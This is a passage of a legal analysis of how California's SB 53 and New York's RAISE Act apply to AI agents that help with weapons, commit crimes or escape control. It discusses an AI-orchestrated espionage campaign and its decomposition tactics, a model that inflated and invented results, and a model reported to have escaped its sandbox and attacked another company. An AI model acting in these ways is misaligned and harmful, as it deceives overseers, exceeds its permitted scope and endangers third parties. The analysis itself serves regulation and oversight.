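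An agent on a long assignment may well do several of these things in one run, and its developer would not need to classify each one. If some of the work is expert-level help with design or testing, the provision applies regardless of the fundraising. Classification matters more when different models, perhaps from different developers, each do one part. The developer of a model that handled only the money or only the storage would have the strongest argument that its model did not do the listed act.

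### "Weapon"

Many dangerous substances have lawful uses, so without a definition of "weapon" it is unclear when such a substance counts as one. Factories and water companies use toxic chemicals in large quantities, and laboratories grow pathogens to develop vaccines. A pathogen in a vaccine laboratory may be biologically identical to one held by a terrorist.

One approach is to count a substance as a weapon only if someone intends to use it to hurt people. This matches everyday speech, in which a kitchen knife becomes a weapon when someone attacks with it, and it keeps ordinary industrial and medical research out of the provision. But the provision would then depend on a human's state of mind, which the developer usually cannot see, even though the model's own knowledge is irrelevant. This definition would also exclude a dangerous pathogen that a well-meaning researcher created with a model's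 help and then released by accident.

The alternative is to define a weapon by its properties, so that a pathogen engineered to spread easily and kill would count as a biological weapon whatever its maker wanted it for. That would cover the accident, but it stretches the word well beyond its usual meaning and would make some legitimate research on dangerous diseases look like weapons work. The purpose-based meaning is more natural. California's Penal Code also gives weight to intention in its definition of a related term, "weapon of mass destruction", which includes the intentional release of industrial agents as a weapon. SB 53 does not refer to that definition, though a Californian court might still look at it for guidance.

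A developer assessing risk in advance has to consider whether someone with a harmful purpose would foreseeably get expert-level help from its model, but does not have to resolve the question for any particular user. The lack of a definition causes more trouble after the event, when officials have to decide, for example, whether a poisonous cloud from a sabotaged chemical plant came from the release of a chemical weapon or from damage to a factory.

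The four weapon categories set a firmer limit. They exclude conventional explosives, so expert-level help with an ordinary bomb does not fall under the assistance provision, even if the bomb could kill hundreds. Adding radioactive material to the same bomb would make it a radiological weapon, which is one of the four categories.

### Help at any degree of autonomy

The human oversight condition applies only to the autonomous-conduct provision. A model can therefore meet the assistance provision whether its user reads and approves every line or leaves it running unattended for days.

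*Holder* suggests how a court would respond to an argument that the oversight condition should apply to both items. The plaintiffs wanted the Court to read a requirement of intent into the ban on supporting terrorist organisations. The Court refused, partly because Congress had included such a requirement in two neighbouring sections but not in the ban. The same reasoning is at least as strong for the state laws, where the oversight condition is in the next item on the same list.

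Human supervision also does not exempt a model from the assistance provision. For most other risks, a human who checks each step makes an agent safer because they may stop a harmful action. But when that person wants the weapon, close supervision may make the help more effective.

Autonomy does have an indirect effect, through the word "assistance". An agent whose user approves each step is plainly assisting that user. An agent that works alone for a month on one instruction is still assisting someone, because it is doing what that person asked. But if an agent takes up weapons work that nobody requested, its user may gain nothing from the weapon and may not know it exists. It is then hard to identify anyone the model is assisting.

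## How the exclusions treat information, actions and other software

A model's work on a weapon can fit the assistance provision without legally creating a catastrophic risk, because both laws exclude certain risks from the definition. California added the exclusions in September 2025 to meet opponents' objections, and they apply to all three provisions. One of the three exclusions is for lawful activity of the federal government, and would cover authorised weapons research in a federal laboratory, for example. The other two concern information that is already public and harm that involves other software, and both raise difficulties when applied to agents.

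### Information that is already public

Under the public-information exclusion, a risk does not count if it comes from "information that a frontier model outputs" and that information is "publicly accessible" in a "substantially similar form" from "a source other than a foundation model".

Suppose someone has published step-by-step instructions for doing something dangerous. One user asks a model for the instructions, and the model repeats them. Another user gives them to an agent, which carries them out. The exclusion was made for the first case, which shows what each element requires.

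**"Information that a frontier model outputs."** The repeated document is plainly information, although neither law defines the word. In ordinary use, information is something a person can learn from. Under both laws, a model's outputs can also include actions, so information seems to be only one kind of output.

A web page that anyone can open is **"publicly accessible."** Neither law settles whether the term also covers an expensive journal, a book held by three libraries or an illegally leaked file. The natural reading is that it covers anything members of the public can get with some money or effort, and the wording does not require lawful publication.

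The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had a narrower exclusion, for information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". In the comments on *My takes on SB 1047*, a LessWrong post, one person thought that a developer could be liable when its model explained public material that an ordinary person would not know. Another replied that the test was whether ordinary people could access the material, not whether they knew it, and that smaller AI models already gave them access to nearly everything in print. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not mention an ordinary person, so a paper that only specialists would find or understand is probably publicly accessible under both.

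The **"substantially similar form"** element restores some of what the laws lost by dropping "ordinary person". A model that repeats a technical paper gives the user its information in the same form. A model that explains the paper to a beginner, answers questions about it and finds the beginner's mistakes gives help that may have no published counterpart. The same LessWrong discussion included a comparison with a popular science lecturer, whom nobody would hold liable if one viewer used the videos to make a weapon. Another commenter replied that people would be much more suspicious of a lecturer who had taught that viewer one to one. Under the current wording, a published lecture could bring a model's similar explanation within the exclusion, but not weeks of individual tuition from the model.

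The exclusion is harder to apply when a model combines facts from fifty public sources. A developer could argue that every fact is public and that "form" refers only to things like language and layout. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection distinguished frontier models from search engines partly because a model can "synthesize that information". The committee also cited the governor's expert working group, which had recommended concentrating on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. If the synthesis is what the model adds, it would be strange for the exclusion to cover it. The exclusion also refers to "a source" in the singular, but this is a weak argument because lawyers usually read the singular as including the plural.

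The information must be publicly available from "a source other than a foundation model," so a developer cannot rely on the fact that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer. Small, free models do not count as public sources either, because the definition of a foundation model sets no minimum amount of computing. SB 1047 was more lenient and ruled out only the large models it regulated and their derivatives, which is why the LessWrong commenter could treat smaller models as a source.

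Web pages that a model wrote are a problem for this element. If a user posts a chatbot's answer on a forum, the forum is a source in the everyday sense, but the information still came from a foundation model. The word "otherwise" before "publicly accessible" suggests that the information must be available independently of the model's own output. Without that requirement, publishing a model's dangerous answer could take the risk outside the definition.

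The model that repeats the published document meets all four elements if the document has a human source. The developer may leave that risk out of its assessment.

### When an agent carries out the document

The agent in the second case reads the same document and then carries out the steps it describes. It finds suppliers, places orders and perhaps sends instructions to a machine. The user may never read the document or learn anything from the agent's work. Any resulting danger comes from carrying out the steps. The exclusion covers only risk from information, so on the ordinary meaning of its words it does not apply.

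The document's availability doesn't change this. The user could have read it before the agent did anything, but he lacked the time, skill or patience to act on it.

Some tool calls do fall within the exclusion. If an agent runs a web search and shows the user a public page, it has taken an action, but any risk comes from what the user reads, just as it would if a model had repeated the page's text. The useful distinction is therefore between risk from what someone learns and risk from what the agent gets done. A single run can involve both, so a developer could leave out the risk from the public pages its agent displayed but still have to assess the risk from the orders the agent placed.

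A public document may also help the developer if its steps are so simple that anyone could follow them. The agent's work is then probably not expert-level assistance, and its contribution to the harm may be too small to be material. This argument does not extend to difficult procedures, because published instructions do not enable most readers to carry them out.

### The argument that a tool call is text

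A developer could object that an agent only outputs text. *How tool use works*, a programming guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, supports the factual part of this objection: "The model never runs anything on its own." If text is information, so is everything an agent outputs. When the document names an item and a quantity, and the tool call contains both, the developer could say that the model has only repeated public information.

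The document and the tool call are alike only in part. A page that recommends buying something contains no buyer, delivery address or payment, whereas an order has all of these, and a seller who receives it will normally ship the goods. No member of the public could have found that order on a website, because it did not exist until the agent placed it. Similarly, a machine's manual may be public, but operating the machine on a particular afternoon has no publicly accessible equivalent. Anthropic's guide makes a similar distinction, noting that a model can describe actions such as sending an email or updating a record, "but only a tool can perform them".

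The objection is strongest when an agent runs published code, since the tool call may match the published text exactly. The answer then has to rest on the source of the risk. When a model prints the code, the risk is that a reader will learn from it or decide to run it, whereas when an agent runs the code, the risk is what it does to a computer, whether or not anyone reads it.

A stronger reason to reject the objection is that it would remove most of the cases the autonomous-conduct provision most obviously covers. Courts try to avoid interpretations that leave a provision with little effect. A model carries out a cyberattack entirely through tool calls, and attackers often use published programs against known weaknesses. If tool calls counted only as information, a model that shut down a hospital network with published commands would fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, and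 only attacks that used new methods would count. Theft by bank transfer could be excluded too, because banks publish instructions for making transfers.

Developers sometimes use a broader comparison than the statutes do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework, which considers only "net new" risks, meaning that nobody could currently bring about the outcome "with existing tools and resources" at, for example, the same scale or cost. A company applying that test might disregard an agent's work because a hired contractor or ordinary software could already do it. The statutes' public-information exclusion has no equivalent for services or tools, so the company could leave out a risk that the laws count, unless it could also show that the agent's contribution was not material.

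### Harm in combination with other software

The last exclusion covers harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software", if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". Every agent relies on other software to execute its tool calls, so without the condition about material contribution, this exclusion would remove agents from the laws altogether.

The exclusion seems to repeat a requirement already in the main definition, which covers only risks to which the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will materially contribute. The two differ slightly because the main definition refers to what the developer does with the model, while the exclusion refers to the model itself. Suppose a company sells control software for chemical plants, and the software includes a model that writes shift reports. If a fault elsewhere in the software opens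 a valve and causes harm, selling the product contributed to that harm, but the model did not.

SB 1047's version was more favourable to developers. It excluded harm if the model had not materially contributed to "the other software's ability to cause or materially enable the harm". Suppose an agent uses another company's specialised design program, which can already produce a dangerous design for anyone who runs it properly. Under SB 1047, the agent's developer could have argued that the agent added nothing to the program's ability. Under the current wording, the test is whether the model contributed to the harm, and an agent that chose the program, supplied its inputs and sent the result to the next tool may well have done so.

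It is less clear how large a contribution must be. BSA, the software industry's trade association, objected in *Senate Bill 53* (2025), a letter opposing the bill, that "materially contribute" was "overly broad and may be indeterminable". The legislature kept the phrase and used it again in this exclusion a few weeks later.

*My takes on SB 1047* gives a strict interpretation, under which a model contributes materially only if the harm would not have happened without it. The writer is not a lawyer but checked this interpretation with a law professor. The post suggests that halving a terrorist's costs would probably not be enough, but that cutting them a hundredfold probably would. Comparing costs is a sensible way to judge the size of a contribution, but requiring that the harm depend on the model seems too strict, because people can contribute to things that would have happened anyway. If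 two people push a car off a cliff and either could have done it alone, both have contributed to its fall.

Planning and coordination can be a material contribution even when other software carries out every step. The clearest case is an agent that receives only a goal. It works out what the project needs, decides the order of the steps, chooses a tool for each one and changes the plan when a supplier refuses an order. The email program, browser and spreadsheet are harmless on their own, but the agent's plan directs them towards the harm. That contribution would be hard to call immaterial merely because the agent's own output was a series of requests.

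At the other extreme, a person might write out every order, with the seller and the quantity, and have the agent submit them. A short program could do the same, so the agent's contribution is probably slight. An agent that follows a human's plan but corrects mistakes along the way falls between the two. Its contribution depends on how much the corrections mattered. Fixing a mistyped postcode is trivial, but the agent may have contributed a great deal if the project would have stalled several times without it.

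Neither law makes the exclusion depend on who owns or runs the other software, though a developer might also argue that the customer created the dangerous combination, since customers often choose the tools and run them on their own computers. According to Anthropic's guide, however, the company's own servers run some tools, including web search and code execution, and it trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with its standard tools for tasks such as running commands and controlling a browser. The customer decides which tools are available, but the model's output determines when and how they are used. A developer that trained its model to use tools this way would struggle to attribute the coordination to someone else's software.

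New York's law separately lets a large frontier developer argue that another "person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. That could include the maker of a tool the agent used. But several parties can be responsible for the same harm, so proving the toolmaker was at fault would not rule out a material contribution by the model.

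## What counts as conduct without meaningful human oversight

The autonomous-conduct provision requires both that the model act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and that its conduct be a cyberattack or one of the four listed crimes. It therefore does not cover an agent that empties strangers' bank accounts while its user approves each transfer, because the user is overseeing it. It also does not cover an agent that sorts photographs for a month while its user is abroad, because sorting photographs is neither a cyberattack nor a listed crime.

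### What "no ... or" requires

In ordinary English, "no" before a list joined by "or" rules out every item. A café with no tea, coffee or milk has none of the three. Conduct therefore falls under the provision only if meaningful oversight, intervention and supervision are all absent. If the absence of one were enough, an agent whose user watched it constantly but never needed to step in would count as acting autonomously, because the user had not intervened.

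"Meaningful" most naturally describes all three nouns. If it described only "oversight", any intervention, even a user changing the font in the agent's report, would take the conduct outside the provision.

Oversight, intervention and supervision overlap in meaning, but they are not synonyms. An intervention is an event in which someone changes or stops something already under way. Supervision suggests following the work as it happens. Oversight is looser and could include a manager's daily review of an agent's progress. Summaries that keep only one of these nouns can therefore make the provision look broader than it is. Singer and Phillips-Robins, for example, describe it as covering attacks and serious crimes "without meaningful human oversight". Suppose a user ignores an agent for a week, except for one moment when he redirects it from one victim to another. The whole week might count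 as autonomous under that wording, but under the statutes the redirection is an intervention, and probably a meaningful one.

### Whose oversight counts, and when

The provision requires "human" involvement but does not specify whose. The next item, the control-evasion provision, refers to the model's "frontier developer or user", so the drafters could have been equally specific here. Oversight by anyone who can direct the model should count, including the developer, a business that builds a product on the model, and the person using it.

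The oversight must come from a human. The New York State Senate's amending bill defines "person" to include companies and associations, but the autonomous-conduct provision uses the word "human." A company's automated filter therefore does not count as oversight unless a member of staff acts on what it flags.

The victim's own staff are one difficult case. A hospital security team that spots an intrusion and blocks part of it has intervened in the everyday sense, but it would be perverse if this self-defence took the attack outside the provision. The better view is that "intervention" and the provision's related nouns refer to people with some responsibility for the model.

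A thief who follows each step his agent takes and corrects its mistakes is supervising it. One could argue that this oversight is not "meaningful", because most writing on AI safety treats human oversight as a protection. But neither law mentions a protective purpose, and the legislature dropped an earlier draft's words about a model that assists in a cyberattack. Ordinary criminal law can deal with the thief, and the provision addresses cases where the model acted without such a supervisor.

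The word "with" ties the oversight to the conduct, so the oversight has to happen during the conduct. Reading the logs the next morning is not oversight of a theft that finished overnight, though it might be oversight of one that lasts a month. Supervising an agent's other work doesn't count either. A user who watches an agent draft letters all day and leaves it running has not overseen its break-in to a company's network that night.

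Neither law specifies whether to judge human oversight across the whole course of conduct or for each part of it. If a person attends to a day-long attack for ten minutes, the attack as a whole had human intervention, but most of its hours had none. A sensible approach is to ask whether the human's involvement extended to the act that caused the harm. Someone who approves a break-in has exercised control over the ordinary steps of breaking in, but not over the agent's unexpected decision to destroy the victim's backups.

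The analysis above concerns an event that has already happened, but a developer assessing risk in advance has to consider whether some users will foreseeably run the model without meaningful oversight. Most customers may supervise their agents, and the product may ask for approval before risky steps, but neither fact rules out unsupervised use if users can switch the approvals off.

### Three tests for human oversight

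There are at least three ways to decide whether a human was sufficiently involved:

- **The goal test:** a human gave the agent its goal.
- **The approval test:** a human approved the key steps.
- **The stop test:** a human could have noticed what was happening and stopped it.

The table shows how each test applies to an agent that steals money from bank accounts. "Yes" means that there is human oversight under that test, which would take the theft outside the provision.

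| What the human did | Goal test | Approval test | Stop test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to steal, then went on holiday | Yes | No | No |
| Chose each victim and approved each transfer | Yes | Yes | Yes, at each approval |
| Watched a live record of the thefts, ready to halt them | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clicked "approve" 300 times without reading | Yes | In form only | Doubtful |
| Asked for a tax return and left; the agent began stealing unasked | No | No | No |

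The goal test is a weak reading of the provision, though it has some moral appeal, since a person who orders a theft seems more responsible for it than a person who fails to stop one. Oversight, intervention and supervision all happen while the conduct is under way, and an order comes before it. People also give nearly every agent its goal. If that were enough to count as oversight, the provision would cover hardly anything except models that committed crimes unasked, many of which would already fall under the control-evasion provision.

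A loose version of the goal test would exclude even some of those cases. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff had given the models a test to complete, but nobody had told them to attack another company. To exclude a case, the goal test should at least require that a human asked for the harmful conduct itself.

The difference between giving an agent a goal and approving its actions is partly one of detail. A user who writes out forty steps, with the account numbers and amounts, and leaves the agent to follow them has effectively approved each step in advance. It would be odd to treat that as less control than clicking "yes" forty times. But the approval covers only what the user foresaw. If the tenth step fails and the agent devises another way to access the bank, the user has not approved the new method.

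The approval test fits the word "intervention" fairly well, because a human who can refuse is deciding whether the conduct continues. The test is hard to apply because someone must decide which steps are key and how much the human must have understood. If an agent labels a theft "update records", a person who approves that step has not approved the theft in any useful sense.

The stop test fits the word "supervision". A driving instructor with a second brake pedal supervises the whole lesson, including the parts where she doesn't touch the pedal. But somebody could, in theory, stop almost any model by shutting down its servers, so the mere possibility of stopping it can't be enough. The human needs to have been paying attention, with enough information to recognise the problem and enough time to act.

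The most defensible reading is that oversight is meaningful if a human knew roughly what the agent was doing or about to do in time to change it, and had the means to do so. Someone who approves the key steps with some understanding of them, or who watches attentively, meets this standard, but someone who sets a goal and leaves does not. Because the legislatures required "no" meaningful involvement, rather than a small amount, close cases should probably fall outside the provision.

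### How European and US military rules describe oversight

The European Union's AI Act has a whole article on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes some uses in hiring and law enforcement. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as it stood in July 2026, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able, as appropriate, to do the following:

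- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or halt it with a stop button or something similar

This is close to the stop test, but adds detail about what a human needs to notice a problem. The point about automation bias also bears on the approval test, since a common failure is for a person to approve whatever the machine proposes. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the act adds an approval requirement. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

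The European article can't simply supply the meaning of the state provision. It requires only that oversight be possible, so a developer could comply while a customer leaves the system unattended. Its stated purpose for oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which a criminal's supervision of his own agent would plainly not serve. The requirements are also not yet in force. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives starting dates of December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and August 2028 for the other.

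The US military's policy on autonomous weapons is more useful for comparing degrees of human control. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines three kinds of system, which correspond roughly to the three tests:

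| Kind of weapon system | Human role | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects the targets, and the weapon engages only those | Approval |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon selects and engages targets, but an operator can intervene and end the engagement before damage becomes unacceptable | Stop |
| Other autonomous | An operator activates the weapon, which then selects and engages targets without further intervention | Goal |

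The Department classes operator-supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous weapons, so a system can be both autonomous and supervised under its definition. The state provision, by contrast, does not cover a model under meaningful supervision. A developer that called its agent "autonomous" in the military sense would therefore not be conceding that the state laws apply to the agent.

The directive's phrase "without further intervention" also gives developers a small argument for the goal test, because "further" implies that activating the weapon was itself an intervention. The state provision does not include that word, and the directive was evidently written mainly to address what happens after activation.

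The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Defense Department Directive 3000.09 is no clearer than "meaningful". The Arms Control Association noted that the directive's 2023 revision again left the phrase unexplained. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, but no replacement text appears to be public. The directive also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so its categories apply only by analogy to the cyberattacks in the state laws.

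In 2026 military usage, human monitoring is a weaker form of control than human initiation. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, described revised targeting guidance that contrasts current "human in the loop" systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". The state provision names supervision separately from intervention, so meaningful human monitoring could be enough to take a model outside it.

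### The espionage campaign of 2025

A real cyberattack shows how much the choice of test matters. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few.

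Human operators chose the targets and built a framework that divided the attacks into small technical tasks for several instances of Claude. Claude mapped the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote programs to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently and that humans contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort.

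A shorter post that Anthropic published under the same title put human involvement at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". According to the full report, the main ones came when operators approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and made the final decisions about which data to take and keep. In one typical sequence Claude worked for one to four hours, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

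On the goal test, this campaign clearly had human oversight, because people chose every target. It also had oversight on the approval test, because people decided whether to move from scanning to breaking in and from access to theft. Their reviews seem to have been substantive. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims carefully.

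The stop test is less clear. Between approvals, Claude made thousands of requests at peak, often several per second, which was too fast for a human to follow each one. The operators could presumably have shut down the framework, but neither document describes anyone watching it continuously. In the database theft example, Claude had already created a hidden account and downloaded the results before an operator reviewed them. If a court considered short enough periods of the campaign separately, it might find some with no meaningful human involvement, though the operators had authorised that general kind of activity earlier.

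On balance, the campaign falls outside the autonomous-conduct provision. The company's shorter post describes an attack carried out "without substantial human intervention", but its full report has a heading about "autonomous operations with human supervision" and describes human oversight concentrated at "strategic decision gates". Human oversight can be meaningful even when it takes little effort. An editor who spends ten minutes on an article that took a reporter a week still decides whether it is published.

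The percentages are therefore weaker evidence about control than they look. They measure who did the work, and a human could do half of the typing in an attack without deciding anything. They are also estimates that Anthropic inferred from the tempo, volume and pattern of requests to its own model. Anthropic could not see planning that the operators did elsewhere, so the true human share may have been larger. SB 53 would not cover the campaign anyway, since the law was not yet in force and neither document reports harm near the threshold.

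If the operators had instead typed in a target and returned two days later to collect the data, the attack would have had human oversight only under the goal test. On the better reading, the provision would cover it.

### A cyberattack does not have to be a crime

Even without oversight, the model's conduct must be either a cyberattack or one of the four crimes listed in the provision. The phrase "if the conduct had been committed by a human" comes after "cyberattack" and applies only to the four crimes, so a developer assessing a cyberattack does not need to decide which computer offence a human would have committed, or with what intent.

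Neither law defines "cyberattack". An unauthorised break-in that shuts down a hospital's network is a cyberattack under any definition. Espionage is less certain, because military lawyers often separate attacks, which disrupt or destroy, from operations that only collect information. Journalists and security companies usually don't make this distinction, and Anthropic called the 2025 campaign both espionage and a cyberattack. A state court would probably follow this everyday usage. A security test done with the owner's permission should not count, even though the commands may be the same, because people don't normally call a test they arranged an attack.

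### Intent when the actor is a model

Applying the four crimes to a model requires deciding when its conduct "would constitute" a crime if a human had committed it. Most crimes combine an act with a state of mind. A traveller who takes a stranger's suitcase from an airport carousel commits theft if she knows it isn't hers and means to keep it, but not if she mistakes it for her own. A model's outputs may look the same with or without such intent, and people disagree about whether models have intentions at all.

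One simple solution is to look only at the act and ignore the mental element, but this would treat accidents as crimes. Any death that an unsupervised model caused would be "murder", and any payment to the wrong account would be "theft". It also fits the wording badly, because a human who does those things by mistake has not committed murder or theft.

The opposite solution, requiring that the model really have the state of mind, would make the provision depend on an unresolved philosophical question and might leave the part about crimes with no application. The legislatures seem to have used a hypothetical human to avoid that question.

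A middle course is to ask what a jury would conclude about a human who had the same information and instructions as the model and took the same actions. Juries can't see into defendants' minds, so they routinely infer intention from behaviour. California's Penal Code provides that intention "is manifested by the circumstances connected with the offense". New York's Penal Law defines "conduct" as an act or omission "and its accompanying mental state", which supports keeping the mental element in the comparison, although that definition governs the criminal code and not the RAISE Act.

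The evidence of intent would come mainly from the record of the agent's run. Suppose a user tells an agent to pay the month's invoices, and it pays a forged one. A human clerk who did that would be a victim of fraud. Suppose instead that the user tells the agent to raise $50,000 by Friday, and it sends emails in the name of a bank, collects money from the people who reply and deletes the messages afterwards. A jury would readily infer that a human who did this meant to steal, and the agent's conduct would be theft by false pretence. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. If that text includes a plan to deceive the recipients, it is strong evidence of intent. The absence of such a plan proves little, because the written reasoning may leave out things that affected the output.

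The comparison to a human is harder to apply when someone has deceived the model. The group behind the 2025 campaign told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm and divided the work into tasks that looked routine. A human contractor who believed the same story might not have intended to steal anything. The people who lied to him would be guilty, because criminal law holds people responsible for crimes they commit through an unwitting helper. But the provision replaces the model with a human, and that human would be innocent. The developer could then argue that the model's conduct was not theft. It would still have to address the separate "cyberattack" category, for which the model's beliefs matter much less.

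Dividing the work among several copies raises a related problem, since each copy may see only its own harmless task. The provision refers to "a frontier model", which gives some support for combining the information all the copies had. But no human has the combined knowledge of ten people who haven't spoken to each other, so the comparison with a human is strained. If one copy planned the whole operation and assigned the tasks, its record is the natural place to look for evidence of what the model knew.

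It is difficult to combine a principal's intention with a model's actions to establish a crime, as a lawyer might want to do when a thief uses an unwitting agent to commit a theft. The words "if the conduct had been committed by a human" refer to one imagined person who did what the model did. The principal's purpose should count if it is stated in the instructions or obvious from them. If he kept it to himself, the model's conduct alone probably doesn't constitute the crime.

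### The four crimes in California and New York

Neither law specifies which jurisdiction's criminal law defines the four crimes. A California court would naturally start with California's Penal Code and a New York court with New York's Penal Law, and the two codes differ on all four.

| Crime | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | Unlawful killing with "malice aforethought", which means an intention to kill or a conscious disregard for human life; also killing during certain felonies | Intentional killing; reckless killing with depraved indifference to life; killing during certain felonies |
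| Assault | An attempt to injure someone violently, with the present ability to do so | Causing physical injury intentionally, recklessly or, with a dangerous instrument, through criminal negligence |
| Extortion | A separate crime: obtaining property or an official act through wrongful force or fear | No separate crime of that name: obtaining property by extortion is a form of larceny |
| Theft | One crime covering stealing, embezzlement and false pretences | No general crime of that name: larceny covers much the same ground |

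The two states differ most in how they define assault. California defines it as "an unlawful attempt, coupled with a present ability, to commit a violent injury" on another person, so a punch that misses is assault, and one that lands is also battery. In New York, a punch that misses is at most an attempted assault, because assault requires an injury.

That difference has little practical effect, because a catastrophic risk of harm to people already involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The mental element matters more. The California Supreme Court held in *People v. Williams* (2001) that recklessness is not enough for assault. The defendant must know facts that would lead a reasonable person to see that the act would directly, naturally and probably result in force against someone. In New York, a person commits assault by consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk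 and injuring someone as a result.

Suppose a model runs a chemical plant with nobody watching. Its sensor readings suggest a one-in-five chance that a damaged tank will leak, and it keeps the plant going to meet a production target. The tank leaks and seriously injures 60 people nearby. A human manager who did that might well be guilty of assault in New York, where recklessness can be enough, but probably not in California, because injury was not the probable result. So the same words in the two laws could cover this kind of malfunction in New York but not in California.

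New York's rule on criminal negligence could extend this further. It covers someone who injures another person with a dangerous instrument, which can include a substance, after failing to perceive a risk that a reasonable person would have perceived. This is the easiest mental element to apply to a model because it depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed. The rule might cover the chemical plant even if nothing in the model's record showed that it had registered the danger. A New York court might avoid such a wide result by giving "assault" its California meaning, on the ground that New York's legislature adopted the definition from California.

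New York's lack of a general crime called "theft" should cause less trouble. Its Penal Law uses the word in the heading "Offenses Involving Theft" and in the names of some specific offences, such as theft of services and identity theft. The general crime is larceny, which includes obtaining property by false pretences. Limiting "the crime of ... theft" to the narrow offences, as a developer could argue for, would leave out ordinary stealing, which nobody drafting a list of serious crimes would have wanted. The wording "theft by false pretense" fits California's code, probably because the definition was written in California.

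"Extortion" differs in scope between the two states. In California, it includes using threats to obtain an official act from a public officer. In New York, extortion is a way of obtaining property, and forcing an official to act would usually be the separate crime of coercion, which the provision does not list. If an unsupervised model blackmailed an inspector into approving an unsafe dam, that would be extortion in California, but in New York the developer could argue that it was not.

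Both codes define murder to include intentional killings and some killings without a specific intent to kill. New York's test for the second kind is demanding because its courts require utter indifference to whether the victim lives or dies. Applying this test to a model by imagining a human in its place is harder than applying a test of intent to kill, because the record may show that intent directly.

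### What the list leaves out

Several serious kinds of conduct don't appear in the autonomous-conduct provision:

- **Making or possessing a weapon.** Neither is in itself one of the four crimes, though New York, like California, has separate offences covering chemical and biological weapons.
- **Attempt.** Attempted murder is a different crime from murder. In California, some failed attacks would still be assaults, because that crime is defined as an attempt.
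- **Conspiracy.** Two people who agree to commit a murder, and take a step towards it, are guilty of conspiracy before anyone dies. Planning among several agents would not count until one of them did something on the list.
- **Aiding and abetting.** The provision has no words about helping another person commit a crime.
- **Manslaughter, kidnapping, arson and other destruction of property.** An unsupervised model could cause two billion dollars of damage with controls that it had permission to use, and unless its conduct amounted to a cyberattack, the provision would have nothing that clearly fitted.

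SB 53 and the RAISE Act omit aiding and abetting, but they may still cover some of it. In both states, a person who intentionally helps a murderer is guilty of murder, so one could argue that a model's help "would constitute the crime of murder" if a human had given it. The counterargument is that the model's own conduct must constitute the crime, and helping a killer is not itself killing. SB 1047 and New York's first version of the RAISE Act both expressly included aiding and abetting, which suggests that drafters did not think that naming the crimes already covered it. The question is open, but a developer arguing that the acts exclude such help would have the stronger case.

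## Which provision covers an agent acting for a human on a weapons task

On a simple reading, the assistance provision covers all CBRN weapons work that an agent does for a human, because the human is getting help. If nobody supervises the agent, the autonomous-conduct provision would also apply, but only when the agent releases the weapon, because making a weapon is not a listed crime. The control-evasion provision would govern cases where an agent goes beyond its instructions or has no principal.

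That answer mostly holds for an agent that does what its principal wants, but it is too simple for one that doesn't, because the autonomous-conduct provision can cover a release whether or not the agent evaded anyone's control.

The table applies the three provisions to six cases. In every case, the harm exceeds the threshold, the model's work is expert-level and contributes materially to the harm, and no exclusion applies.

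| Case | Assistance provision | Autonomous-conduct provision | Control-evasion provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model advises and the human acts | Yes | No | No |
| 2. The agent acts and the human approves each step | Yes | No, if the approvals are real | No, unless the agent hides what a step does |
| 3. The human gives one instruction and the agent works alone for weeks on making the weapon | Yes, on the better reading | Not for making the weapon; possibly for a theft or cyberattack along the way | Only if the agent gets round its developer's or user's controls |
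| 4. The agent, unsupervised, also releases the weapon | Yes | Usually, if the release kills or injures people | Only if the agent gets round its developer's or user's controls |
| 5. The agent goes beyond what its principal asked | Yes, if the principal wanted a weapon; otherwise doubtful | Usually, if the agent releases the weapon unsupervised | Yes, if it got round controls; doubtful if it only overstepped |
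| 6. The agent has no principal | Doubtful, unless it helps some other human | Usually, if the agent releases the weapon | Yes, if it escaped; doubtful if its user abandoned it |

### Published commentary

No published legal commentary appears to address which provision covers an agent's weapons work, so the answers in the table are original analysis. No court or agency has endorsed them.

The commentary closest to this question concerns the Hugging Face attack. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the attack under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. They analysed the kinds of critical safety incident, not the three provisions, and did not discuss weapons. Their warning that deception is hard to define when it depends on an agent's "intentions" applies equally to evasion. Bailey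 (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, stated flatly that the attack would not have triggered reporting in any of the three states, but did not analyse the definition.

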